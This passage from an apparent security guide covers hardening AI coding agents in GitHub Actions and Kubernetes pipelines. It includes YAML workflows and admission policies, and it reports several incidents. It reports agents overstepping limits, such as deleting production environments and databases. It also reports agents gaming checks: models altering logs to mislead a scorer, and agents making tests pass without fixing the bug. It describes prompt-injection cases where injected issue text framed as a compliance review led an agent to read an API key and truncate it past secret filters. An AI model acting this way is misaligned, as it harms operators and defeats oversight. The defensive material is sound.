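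GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the fix made in June. Jobs that outsiders can trigger and that run in the context of the default branch can now read the main cache but not write to it. Scheduled and manually started jobs can still write to it, so the nightly issue-sorting agent could still poison the cache. A workflow's author can also restore write access for other jobs with the `cache-mode` setting. The most dependable protection is for the release job not to restore any cache. The job will take longer, but releases are rare compared with test runs.

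### Runners on the company's own cluster

GitHub's hosted machines contain nothing belonging to the company except what the job brings, and GitHub deletes them afterwards. Many companies run their own runners in Kubernetes to save money or to reach internal systems, and an agent on such a runner can reach those systems too. Like any other pod, the runner pod may also have access to neighbouring services and the cloud metadata address. The malicious code in the March campaign tried to contact that address.

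The runner's own permissions can matter as much. Actions Runner Controller, GitHub's software for running jobs in Kubernetes, has a mode that starts each job's containers as separate pods. The runner's service account then needs permission to create pods, which also gives it access to the namespace's Secrets. Another mode runs Docker inside the pod in a privileged container, with the same consequences for the node as in a developer's workspace. Agent jobs should avoid both modes where possible. The checkout agent can easily do so because the test database already runs as its own pod.

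GitHub advises that self-hosted runners for `pull_request_target` jobs should have no access to internal resources and should each be used for only one run. The same advice suits any job that runs an agent. The shop should put agent runners in a separate namespace, with a microVM runtime and the egress rules described earlier. The runner program shares the pod with the agent and has to reach GitHub to receive the job and upload results, so the network rules can't block GitHub. The proxy therefore has to limit what requests to GitHub can do.

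### Microsoft's test of a pipeline agent

In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude in a GitHub workflow to review pull requests or respond to issues. Microsoft's researchers built a test workflow that people without write access could trigger, then placed instructions in GitHub text the agent reads, such as an issue or a comment.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem. In workflows that outsiders can trigger, the agent's shell commands ran in a sandbox without the secrets. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the process that held the Anthropic API key. The injected text presented the task as a compliance review, and the model used the tool to read the key. The text also included an instruction to leave off part of the key, so GitHub's filter for known secret formats didn't recognise it in the output.

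An attacker could then have collected the key from an issue comment, a web request or, in some configurations, the public log. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking reads of the sensitive files. Workflows pinned to an older version don't get the fix.

This was a laboratory test of one vendor's product, and Microsoft reports no theft through this route. Codex has a similar weakness, however, because its sandbox also covers only the shell tool. An hour of automated testing without access to the code found nothing. The researchers succeeded after giving an AI model the action's source code and directing its analysis, which attackers can also do.

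Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent workflow should never have all three of these properties at once: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The tested workflow had all three. Microsoft also suggests telling the model that issue text is data, but only as an extra layer of defense. The experiments with warnings in the previous section give little reason to rely on this instruction.

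### Two attacks through issue-handling agents

Microsoft began this research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an outsider opened an issue on a fork of a large open-source documentation project, where an agent read each new issue and could search and read files and open a pull request. The issue looked like a request for diagnostic features, but it contained a sequence of steps for the agent. The agent followed them and added an invisible image tag to a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the published page would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker.

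Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to try out payloads, and doesn't report that anyone merged the change. Hiding credentials wouldn't have helped, because the attack involved no secret and the agent used only the tools its owner had given it. Many companies also want their agents to open pull requests. A check on the content of the change or a careful reviewer could have caught the tag.

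The unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in February 2026, which installed OpenClaw, did more damage. Cline's repository ran Claude with shell access on every new issue and put the issue's title into the prompt. This triage job had no publishing keys, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did. Khan published this attack route on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow. But one exposed publishing key stayed valid, and on 17 February somebody used it to publish the release.

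The triage agent didn't need a shell to label issues, and the release job shouldn't have trusted files from a cache that the triage job could write to. The publishing key also worked from any computer, so the stolen key stayed useful long after the workflow had ended.

### Separating the agent from the writes

The remedy is to split the work so that no job both runs an agent and holds anything worth stealing. GitHub has built this pattern into Agentic Workflows, a tool in which a developer describes a task in a Markdown file and a compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, it left public preview on 28 October and is available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages:

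1. A first job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow may do so and cleans the incoming text. It disables mentions of users, turns HTML tags into plain text, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long input. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that pull requests from forks don't start an agent unless the author of the workflow allows them.
2. The agent works in a container with a read-only token. A firewall limits it to listed domains, and a separate proxy holds the key for the model's API. Another container holds the credentials for MCP servers.
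3. When the agent wants to open a pull request or post a comment, a tool records the request without carrying it out. The job saves these requests as a JSON file, along with a patch of any code changes. GitHub calls this mechanism safe outputs.
4. A detection job, with no write permission, examines the saved files. By default, a second model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the workflow stops. Fixed rules also limit the kinds and number of writes, for example to three pull requests per run.
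5. Separate jobs, without an agent, make the approved changes. The job that posts a comment can write to issues only, and the job that opens a pull request can write to code and pull requests.

The second and fifth stages are the strongest because GitHub's own permission checks enforce them whatever the model does, so even a fully hijacked agent can't push code. The first stage is weaker because it removes formatting tricks but leaves instructions in plain English unchanged.

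The detection model may also be unreliable, because it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. GitHub's *Threat Detection* fairly describes it as an additional layer. The model normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one may mislead the other. A workflow's author can add conventional scanners for secrets and risky code, which don't follow instructions in the text they scan. These scanners can still miss a harmful change that looks like ordinary code.

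InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs that the author adds. The compiler's strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent, so a team should leave it on.

GitHub documents two further limits. Any code in the agent's container can use the model through the proxy, so a poisoned library can't steal the key but can run up charges on it. The container can share the machine's home folder so that the agent can use the compilers installed on the machine. If an earlier step saved a login there, the agent might be able to access it, so login steps belong in another job.

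A team can build the same pattern by hand. The checkout agent's job produces only a patch, and a fixed script on a different machine checks it and opens the pull request.

```yaml
name: fix-checkout-test
on: workflow_dispatch                # someone with write access starts it
permissions: {}                      # no rights unless a job lists them
jobs:
  agent:
    runs-on: agent-pods              # isolated pods, one job each
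    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
    - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_HASH
      with:
        persist-credentials: false   # keep the job token out of Git's settings
    - run: run-checkout-agent        # the harness, part of the runner's image
    - run: |
        git add --all services/checkout
        git diff --cached --binary > fix.patch
    - uses: actions/upload-artifact@FULL_COMMIT_HASH
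      with:
        name: fix
        path: fix.patch

  propose:
    needs: agent
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest           # a machine the agent never used
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
    - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_HASH
    - uses: actions/download-artifact@FULL_COMMIT_HASH
      with:
        name: fix
        path: ${{ runner.temp }}
    - env:
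        GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
      run: |
        git apply --index "$RUNNER_TEMP/fix.patch"
        # stop if the patch changes anything outside the service's source code
        if git diff --cached --no-renames --name-only |
             grep -v '^services/checkout/src/'; then
          exit 1
        fi
        git switch -c agent/fix-checkout-test
        git -c user.name=checkout-agent -c user.email=agent@shop.example \
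          commit -m "Fix checkout test"
        git push origin agent/fix-checkout-test
        gh pr create --head agent/fix-checkout-test \
          --title "Fix checkout test" --body "Proposed by the checkout agent"
```

The agent could tamper with anything in its own job, including later steps, so the second job treats the patch as hostile. It never runs the patched code. It also takes no text from the agent for the title or the shell command, which avoids the mistake at Ultralytics. The previous section's check for instruction files belongs in the same script, because a file such as `AGENTS.md` could sit inside the source folder. If the fix needs a newer library, the script rejects the patch, and the separate lockfile job has to handle the update.

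A single GitHub setting controls whether workflows may create and approve pull requests. The second job needs this setting on, so the branch rules must require approval from a person.

### Pinning actions by hash

Each `FULL_COMMIT_HASH` above stands for the 40-character hash that identifies an exact version of the action. Most workflows name a version tag such as `v4`, which the action's owner, or someone who steals the owner's credentials, can move to different code at any time. In March 2025, attackers moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action for listing changed files, to code that printed secrets into build logs. Houwing traces the attack to an earlier compromise of another action, which most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot. Workflows that named the hash of an earlier, clean version kept running that version.

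Houwing describes "impostor commits", where an attacker pushes code to a fork and refers to it as if it belonged to the original action. A pull request that only updates a hash could therefore point to an attacker's code, and a reviewer can't tell from the hash. @IT's *「もう開発者はシークレットを使うな」 GitHubが「今日できる」4つのセキュリティ対策を紹介* (2026) reports that GitHub's April advice recommends treating such updates from outsiders as suspicious.

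Pinning also delays security fixes. When GitHub extended the checkout action's new protection to older versions in July, workflows that used a major version tag received it automatically, except those on version 1, but workflows pinned to a hash did not. A team that pins needs a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot to propose updates, and someone to review them. That extra work is reasonable for the release workflow. The compiler for Agentic Workflows pins actions by hash automatically.

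A pinned action can still download other software when it runs, including the newest version of a coding agent, which is another reason to fix the harness's version in the image.

### Publishing without stored keys

The attacker in the Cline incident needed only a copied publishing key. With Trusted Publishing, a package registry instead accepts releases from a named workflow in a named repository, so there is no publishing key to copy. The workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token, in an exchange like the one for cloud credentials. @IT lists npm, PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the registries that support Trusted Publishing. If a package suddenly stops using it, the public can treat the change as a warning sign that the release may come from someone with a stolen key.

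The old key has to go as well. Two of the four malicious Ultralytics releases came from a token that had outlived its purpose.

Trusted Publishing doesn't protect against code that runs inside the release workflow, because that code can request the same identity. Building the software and publishing it should therefore be separate jobs. The build job runs the install scripts of many libraries, any of which could be hostile. Only the publishing job needs the identity, and all it does is upload the finished file.

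### Signed build provenance

Provenance is a signed statement, produced during the build, that records which repository, commit and workflow an artifact came from. CNCF suggests using in-toto, a project for such signed records, for each pipeline step. In-toto also underlies SLSA, a widely used framework for build security. Cosign can attach the statements to container images, and Notation lets a consumer check an image's signature independently of the pipeline that produced it. The signature is only useful if the build steps can't access the signing identity, and SLSA requires this separation at its higher levels.

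Provenance shows where an artifact came from, but not whether its source or libraries were sound. In the Ultralytics attack, a provenance check would have flagged the two releases that the attackers uploaded themselves, because no project workflow had built them. It would have passed the other two, because the project's own release workflow built them from the proper repository and the malicious code came in through the cache. The malicious dforge-mcp release also had valid provenance, because the attacker had changed the source code before the real pipeline built it.

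It also doesn't record what influenced the source. If an injected instruction leads the checkout agent to write a harmful change and someone merges it, the resulting image will still have a valid statement. The statement at least names the commit, which is a starting point for an investigation, and the shop can trace that commit to the agent because the script above commits under the agent's own name.

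### The checkout agent's pipeline

Applied to the checkout service, these measures produce five jobs. The agent runs only in the first.

| Job | Started by | Rights and credentials | What runs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A person with write access | Read the repository; model API and package mirror through the credential proxy; password for the test database | The agent and the failing test |
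| Propose | The end of the agent job | Write to code and pull requests; no stored secrets | A fixed script that treats the patch as data |
| Test | The pull request | Read the repository; no secrets | The changed code and its tests |
| Build | A merge to the main branch | Read the repository; no secrets and no cache | The merged code and its libraries' install scripts |
| Publish | The end of the build job | Short-lived identity that the registry accepts from this workflow | A fixed script that signs and uploads the image |

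In this pipeline, a person starts the agent job, although the shop wanted it to start automatically. The shop could later add a trigger for failed tests on the main branch. It shouldn't let failures on outsiders' pull requests start the agent, because then anyone could choose what the agent reads by writing a test that fails with a message they wrote.

The agent still reads the test's output, so a malicious library can steer it. At worst, the agent writes a patch inside the service's source folder that looks like a fix but contains a flaw. The patch passes the path check and may also get past a detection model, so a human reviewer has to catch the flaw.

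The patch can also carry instructions for another agent. Many projects have an AI reviewer that reads every pull request, and an attacker could use a code comment to tell it to approve the change or post something it shouldn't. The reviewer needs the same separation as the checkout agent, with read-only rights and no ability to approve. An agent that fixes failing builds has the same problem because it reads logs that the patched code writes.

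If the shop merges an update to a library that is already compromised, the attack can succeed without an agent. The library's install script runs in the build job, where there are no secrets to steal, but it can still alter the image before the publish job signs it. The lockfile and the waiting period for new releases make this less likely. Nothing in the pipeline can reliably detect the change, because the publish job receives the altered image as the build's normal output.

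## Review and deployment checks before production

The checkout agent's patch has to leave the sandbox to be useful, but the limits on the pod don't cover the patch's code. The patch may contain an accidental mistake or a flaw that an injected instruction led the model to write, and NVIDIA's guidance covers neither. Reviewers, tests, the deployment system and the cluster's own checks have to catch a bad change before it reaches customers.

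### From a pull request to a running pod

In a typical cloud-native team, the patch goes through these steps:

1. Branch protection, a set of rules on the code host, refuses direct pushes to the main branch. It requires an approval and passing tests before a merge.
2. A colleague reads the change.
3. The pipeline runs the tests on the changed code.
4. Somebody merges the change, and the pipeline builds, signs and uploads a new container image.
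5. Another pull request puts the new image's digest into the deployment manifest, the file that describes how Kubernetes should run the service.
6. After that merge, a GitOps controller such as Argo CD or Flux compares the cluster with the repository and sends the difference to the API server.
7. The API server runs admission control, its checks on a request before it stores the change. Kubernetes then replaces the old pods.

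Branch rules need adjustment for agents. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but when a workflow opens the pull request, the developer who started the agent could approve it alone. CNCF rules out self-approval for agents, and the team should extend this to whoever gave the agent its task. New commits should cancel earlier approvals, because otherwise someone could add code after the review. The team should also make the tests a required check, since GitHub doesn't automatically run them on a pull request that a workflow opened with its own job token.

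An agent can make a test pass without fixing the bug. In the shop's pipeline, the script that opens the pull request rejects changes outside the service's source folder, so the agent can't delete or weaken tests kept elsewhere. But it could write code that returns the expected total only for the order used in the test. A reviewer might catch this, and so might another test that the agent never saw.

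### What reviewers catch

Reviewers seem to look harder at security-related changes proposed by agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that GitHub projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 77.3% of their other ones, and that reviewers asked for changes more often on the security-related ones. The merge rate for security-related pull requests ranged from about half for Copilot and Devin to 86.6% for Codex, but the Codex figure may reflect the particular pull requests in the dataset.

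Reviewers still miss some problems despite the extra attention. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), agents' security patches often contain the same few weaknesses, such as injection flaws and path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. Projects merged many of these patches anyway and rejected others for minor issues.

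A fix to a failing test carries no security label, so it probably gets less scrutiny than the patches in these studies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which projects merged pull requests co-written by AI faster than human ones, with fewer comments and reviews. Agents can also open pull requests faster than people can read them, which makes this worse.

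Reviewers in the *AI Teammates* study often decided on configuration changes faster than on changes to security mechanisms. This is risky in Kubernetes, where one line in a manifest can give a pod a different service account or put it under a looser network policy. Branch rules can require a platform engineer's approval for any change to manifests, roles or network policies.

### Two admission policies

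Admission control is the last check before a pod runs, and it applies no matter who sends the request. Hugging Face tightened its admission controls after the July intrusion, in which the attacker went from a data-processing worker to controlling a node, but it doesn't say which rules it added. The policy below blocks privileged containers and host mounts (volumes that expose the node's files), which are two direct ways to get from a pod to its node.

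```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-node-access
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: containers                 # including setup and debugging containers
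    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([]) +
      object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
      c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false) == false)
    message: Privileged containers are not allowed.
  - expression: object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v, !has(v.hostPath))
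    message: Pods may not mount the node's files.
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c, c.image.startsWith('registry.example/'))
    message: Images must come from the shop's registry.
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: no-node-access
spec:
  policyName: no-node-access
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
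    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
      - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
        operator: NotIn
        values: [kube-system]        # network and storage drivers need the node
```

The "restricted" profile from the isolation section also forbids both things, but it depends on a namespace label that anyone who can edit the namespace can remove. The API server sets the label used here, so nobody can exempt a namespace by changing it. However, an administrator can define a storage volume that points to a folder on a node, and the check doesn't catch a pod that claims that volume. Agents should therefore have no right to create such volumes.

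Kubernetes' built-in policies can't check a signature. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* describes a policy type that can, for clusters that run the Kyverno policy engine:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1   # older releases use a beta or alpha version
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: signed-images-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchConstraints:
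    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  matchImageReferences:
  - glob: "registry.example/*"       # the rule ignores all other images
  attestors:
  - name: publisher
    cosign:
      key:
        data: |                      # public half of the publish job's key
          -----BEGIN PUBLIC KEY-----
          REPLACE_WITH_THE_KEY
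          -----END PUBLIC KEY-----
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      images.containers.map(image,
      verifyImageSignatures(image, [attestors.publisher])).all(n, n > 0)
    message: The publish job has not signed this image.
```

This rule doesn't check images from other registries, so the earlier policy requires the shop's registry. A team whose pods use init containers has to add them to the expression. By default, Kyverno also adds the image's digest to the pod, so nobody can swap the image behind a tag after the check. Both policies should run in a warning mode first, and the team should then submit a pod that each policy should reject.

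Neither policy checks what the code does. Both would accept a checkout image that charges customers twice, if somebody merged the code and the publish job signed the result. A signature, like build provenance, only identifies where an image came from. The policies also do not block harmful changes to other objects, such as a Deployment scaled to zero replicas or a deleted storage claim. The rule for restarts in the credentials section covers one such case.

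### Proposing a change and applying it

CNCF wants a strict separation between agents that recommend a release and agents that execute it. Under GitOps, the checkout agent can only propose a change. A person merges it, and the controller applies what is in the repository without taking instructions from the agent. CNCF also asks for explicit approval of production deployments, deletions, data exports, privilege increases and network policy changes.

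This works only if no other route to production exists. An agent with a cluster login or a cloud key can skip some or all of the checks:

| Route to production | Code review | Admission control |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull request | Yes | Yes |
| Direct request to the Kubernetes API | No | Yes |
| Direct request to the cloud provider's API | No | No |
| Direct connection to the database | No | No |

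The controller needs broad rights in the cluster, so anyone who can merge into the repository it reads effectively has those rights. The shop should keep its manifests in a separate repository that the checkout agent can't write to. Reviewers also need to know whether the controller deletes objects when their files are removed from the repository, because if it does, a cleanup that looks harmless could remove a live service.

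A controller can also undo direct changes. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* gives the example of an administrator who widens an agent's permissions while troubleshooting and forgets to change them back. Argo CD can detect the difference and restore the old permissions, but not data that the agent deleted in the meantime.

### The Amazon outage of December 2025

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted a customer-facing AWS system for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and changes did not need the second person's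 approval that Amazon normally requires. The report also described another outage involving Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon rejects much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same thing. The company says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the event. It also says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false.

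The two accounts disagree about blame and scale, but both describe an identity that could do more than the task required. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, which is a reason to restrict the role whoever uses it. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that this check had been missing. A colleague who saw a request to delete a live environment would very likely have stopped it. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but neither account says whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off.

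### The Railway deletion of April 2026

The PocketOS agent also called the interface of Railway, a cloud provider, directly, so neither code review nor admission control applied. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had account scope, the widest of Railway's access levels. A project token can cover a single environment, but Railway concedes that its setup screens didn't make the right choice obvious.

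Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours but immediately erased those deleted through its API. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours.

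Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, although Railway says it keeps separate disaster copies offsite. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), and now delays the deletion of backups too.

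A token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have turned it into a shorter outage. Abdelwahab also promotes Railway's MCP server, which gives agents predefined tools. An agent can still call a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### Approving commands one at a time

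In principle, a person could have stopped either deletion by refusing one command. By default, many coding agents ask a person to approve commands, but people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of them, and the company later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence that people aren't reading, because most commands are harmless.

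Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that approves or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. About 10% of the commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

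The testers weren't working on their own code, and they might take more care with a production system. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the classifier is its alternative to prompts. But other evidence supports the result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as sorting email and planning a trip. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the request. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less than prompts did.

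Approval prompts also often fail to show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because it would otherwise have prompted them hundreds of times per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script to run.

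Users also approve whole classes of commands to avoid further prompts. As of June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command line had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python, which in effect allows any command. NVIDIA advises asking for approval every time an action would break the isolation, which rules out standing approvals for those actions.

Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, because they ask for approval only when they need to go outside the sandbox, mostly for internet access. The checkout agent's pod needs no prompts, and the only approval is on the pull request. Any command within the pod's limits can run, and any other command fails.

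Approval still helps when requests are rare and the approver can see the consequences. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual commands. They may reject many plans because of design rather than danger, but they are at least reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products provide the most information with plans and file edits, while the far more common command prompts often show a single raw line. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

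A useful approval prompt for the PocketOS agent would have shown the volume's name, the word "production" and a warning that the deletion was irreversible. It would also have gone to someone who wasn't already clicking through that session's other requests.

Classifiers can reasonably replace routine permission prompts, but they are less suitable for production changes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted vague consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

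### Recovering from a bad change

Some bad changes will pass every check, so the damage depends on how quickly the team can reverse them. Delayed deletion is the cheapest protection, but somebody has to notice the loss before the delay ends, and the service is down until the team restores the deleted resource. Delayed deletion also doesn't help if an agent empties a table inside a database that still exists. Recovering that data requires backups that let the team restore it to a particular point in time.

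Backups must be out of reach of any identity that can delete the original data. The safest place is a separate cloud account where the backup job can add copies but not remove them. The team should also practise a restore, ideally before it gives any agent production access. When Kubernetes creates a volume on request, it usually deletes the disk by default once someone deletes the volume's claim. Setting the reclaim policy to `Retain` keeps the disk.

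A staged rollout limits how many customers a bad code version affects. Kubernetes replaces pods gradually by default, but it checks only whether each new pod reports ready. A checkout service that starts normally but charges people twice would pass. The shop should send a small share of orders to the new version first, and compare its failed payments and average charges with the old version's before sending more. To roll back, somebody reverts the manifest change, and the controller restores the previous image.

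Database changes are harder to reverse than code changes, because going back to the old code doesn't bring back a deleted column. A common practice is to release code that no longer uses the column, wait until the team is confident in it, and delete the column in a later pull request. An agent's pull request should never combine the code change with the deletion.

### Raising autonomy in stages

Some teams will want agents that act on production without waiting for a merge. InfoQ's article describes how to get there in phases, using an approach developed for an agent that diagnoses incidents on Kubernetes. The agent's code stays the same, but each phase has its own service account, credentials and network policy. Teams move to a new phase through a reviewed configuration change.

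| Phase | What the agent may do | Main conditions for the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Read production data; people check its diagnoses afterwards | 100 incidents, over 95% diagnosed correctly, no unsafe attempts |
| Read-only assist | Recommend a diagnosis to the engineer on call | 150 incidents, over 90% agreement, over 80% accepted with minimal edits |
| Limited remediation | Take low-risk actions, such as restarting a pod, after approval | 100 actions, over 99% successful, under 1% rolled back, sign-off from two leads |
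| Autonomous | Resolve routine incidents and escalate the rest | |

The agent drops back a phase if its accuracy falls below 92% over 30 days, if more than 2% of its actions need a rollback, or if it acts outside its permitted scope. Automatic demotion is the best part of the design, because teams rarely remove permissions that seem to be working.

With 100 actions, a success rate above 99% requires zero failures, but an agent that fails 2% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of achieving that. The sample also gives almost no information about the risk of rare disasters such as the PocketOS deletion. Engineers who accept recommendations by habit would inflate the operator agreement rate, which the team is using to justify more autonomy. Including some incidents with deliberately wrong diagnoses would show whether the engineers are still checking.

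The permissions in InfoQ's example are also too broad. In the limited phase, the agent's account can patch and delete pods and events. Permission to patch a pod, as with a Deployment, includes changing its container image, and deleting events removes part of the cluster's record of what happened. An agent that restarts pods only needs permission to delete them, since Kubernetes creates replacements. The permissions also don't depend on the operator's approval, so a hijacked agent could act without it unless something outside the agent, such as the broker from the credentials section, withholds the credential until a person agrees.

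InfoQ advises each team to set its own thresholds. Meeting the article's thresholds would take the shop a total of 350 incidents, or almost seven years if the checkout service hangs once a week. A small team could reasonably stop at the third phase and let the engineer on call approve each restart. At one request a week, the engineer is likely to read each one.

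## Logging, detection and stopping an agent

A team needs to notice a deleted volume in time to restore it, and to stop a misbehaving agent quickly enough to limit the damage. Both depend on records the agent can't alter and a stop procedure the team has already practised.

### What each record shows

Suppose the checkout agent runs the failing test, and a poisoned library in the test starts a second program. The program searches the pod for credentials and tries to send them to an unknown server. Five kinds of record could each cover part of this attack, but none covers all of it.

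| Record | What it contains about this action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The model's request to run the test, and the test's output | The second program, unless it printed something |
| Runtime sensor | Each program that started, the files it opened and the connections it tried | Why the agent ran the test |
| Proxy log | The hostname, the time, the pod's address and the refusal | Connections that don't use the proxy |
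| Kubernetes audit log | Any request the program made to the Kubernetes API | Everything else inside the pod |
| Cloud log | Any use of a cloud credential | Everything else inside the pod |

The harness writes the transcript inside the pod, where other programs may be able to change it, so each entry should be sent out of the pod immediately. OpenAI found that models in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to mislead the automated scorer. None of the attempts it observed changed the copies that its graders and monitors read. CNCF suggests OpenTelemetry for the log format, an open standard with common conventions for recording which tool an agent called.

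Runtime sensors such as Falco and Tetragon run on each node and monitor the system calls that programs make to the node's kernel. The isolation recommended earlier interferes with this. In a Kata microVM, the test's system calls go to the pod's own kernel, so a sensor on the node detects little more than a running virtual machine. gVisor can pass its own events to Falco. A sensor inside the microVM would detect more, but an attacker who took over the pod's kernel could switch it off. For the checkout agent, the microVM's isolation is probably worth more than the sensor's data, which makes the proxy log the main record of what the pod tried to do.

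If the program bypasses the proxy, the network policy blocks the connection but leaves no record, because a NetworkPolicy has no logging of its own. Some network plugins, including Cilium, can log dropped connections, and the team should turn this on for the agents' namespace.

The API server writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy that says what to record. On many managed clusters the provider sets the policy, and the customer only switches the log on. The policy below suits a cluster that runs agents:

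```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]      # one entry per request is enough
rules:                               # the first rule that matches applies
- level: Metadata                    # who asked and the answer, not the contents
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "configmaps", "serviceaccounts/token"]
- level: Request                     # for agents, also the object they submitted
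  userGroups: ["system:serviceaccounts:agents"]
- level: Metadata                    # everyone else
```

The order matters because a fuller record of a Secret would copy its value into the log.

The audit log also may not show which agent caused a Secret to be read. When a pod loads a Secret as it starts, the node fetches the Secret, so the log records the node's account as the reader. If a hijacked restart agent changed a Deployment to load a payment key, the agent's name would appear only on the change to the Deployment. An alert on Secret reads by agents would miss this, so the team also needs an alert on changes to which Secrets a Deployment loads.

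### Joining records by identity

The transcript identifies the agent by session number, the sensor by container, the proxy by network address, the audit log by service account and the cloud log by role. Kubernetes reuses pod addresses, so an address in the proxy log identifies a pod only when combined with the time.

The launcher can solve most of this by giving each task an ID and putting it in the pod name, the cloud session name and the commit. One service account for each kind of agent is enough, because current versions of Kubernetes record the pod's name next to the account when a pod uses its own token.

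This fails if agents share a credential. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for its package cache, so the login alone couldn't identify which agent made a request. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads after the cache failed in early July. The same problem arises when an agent uses a developer's login. CNCF also wants each agent to have a named human owner, so that responders know whom to call when an alert fires.

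### Two alerts for the checkout agent

The checkout agent has so few permissions that its normal pattern fits in a short table.

| Record | Normal for this task | Worth an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | No requests at all | Any request, above all a read of a Secret |
| Proxy and network logs | Model API, checkout repository, package mirror, test database | Refused connections to many different destinations |
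| Code host | One branch and one pull request | Any other write |
| Launcher | Finished within four hours | A request to renew credentials after that |

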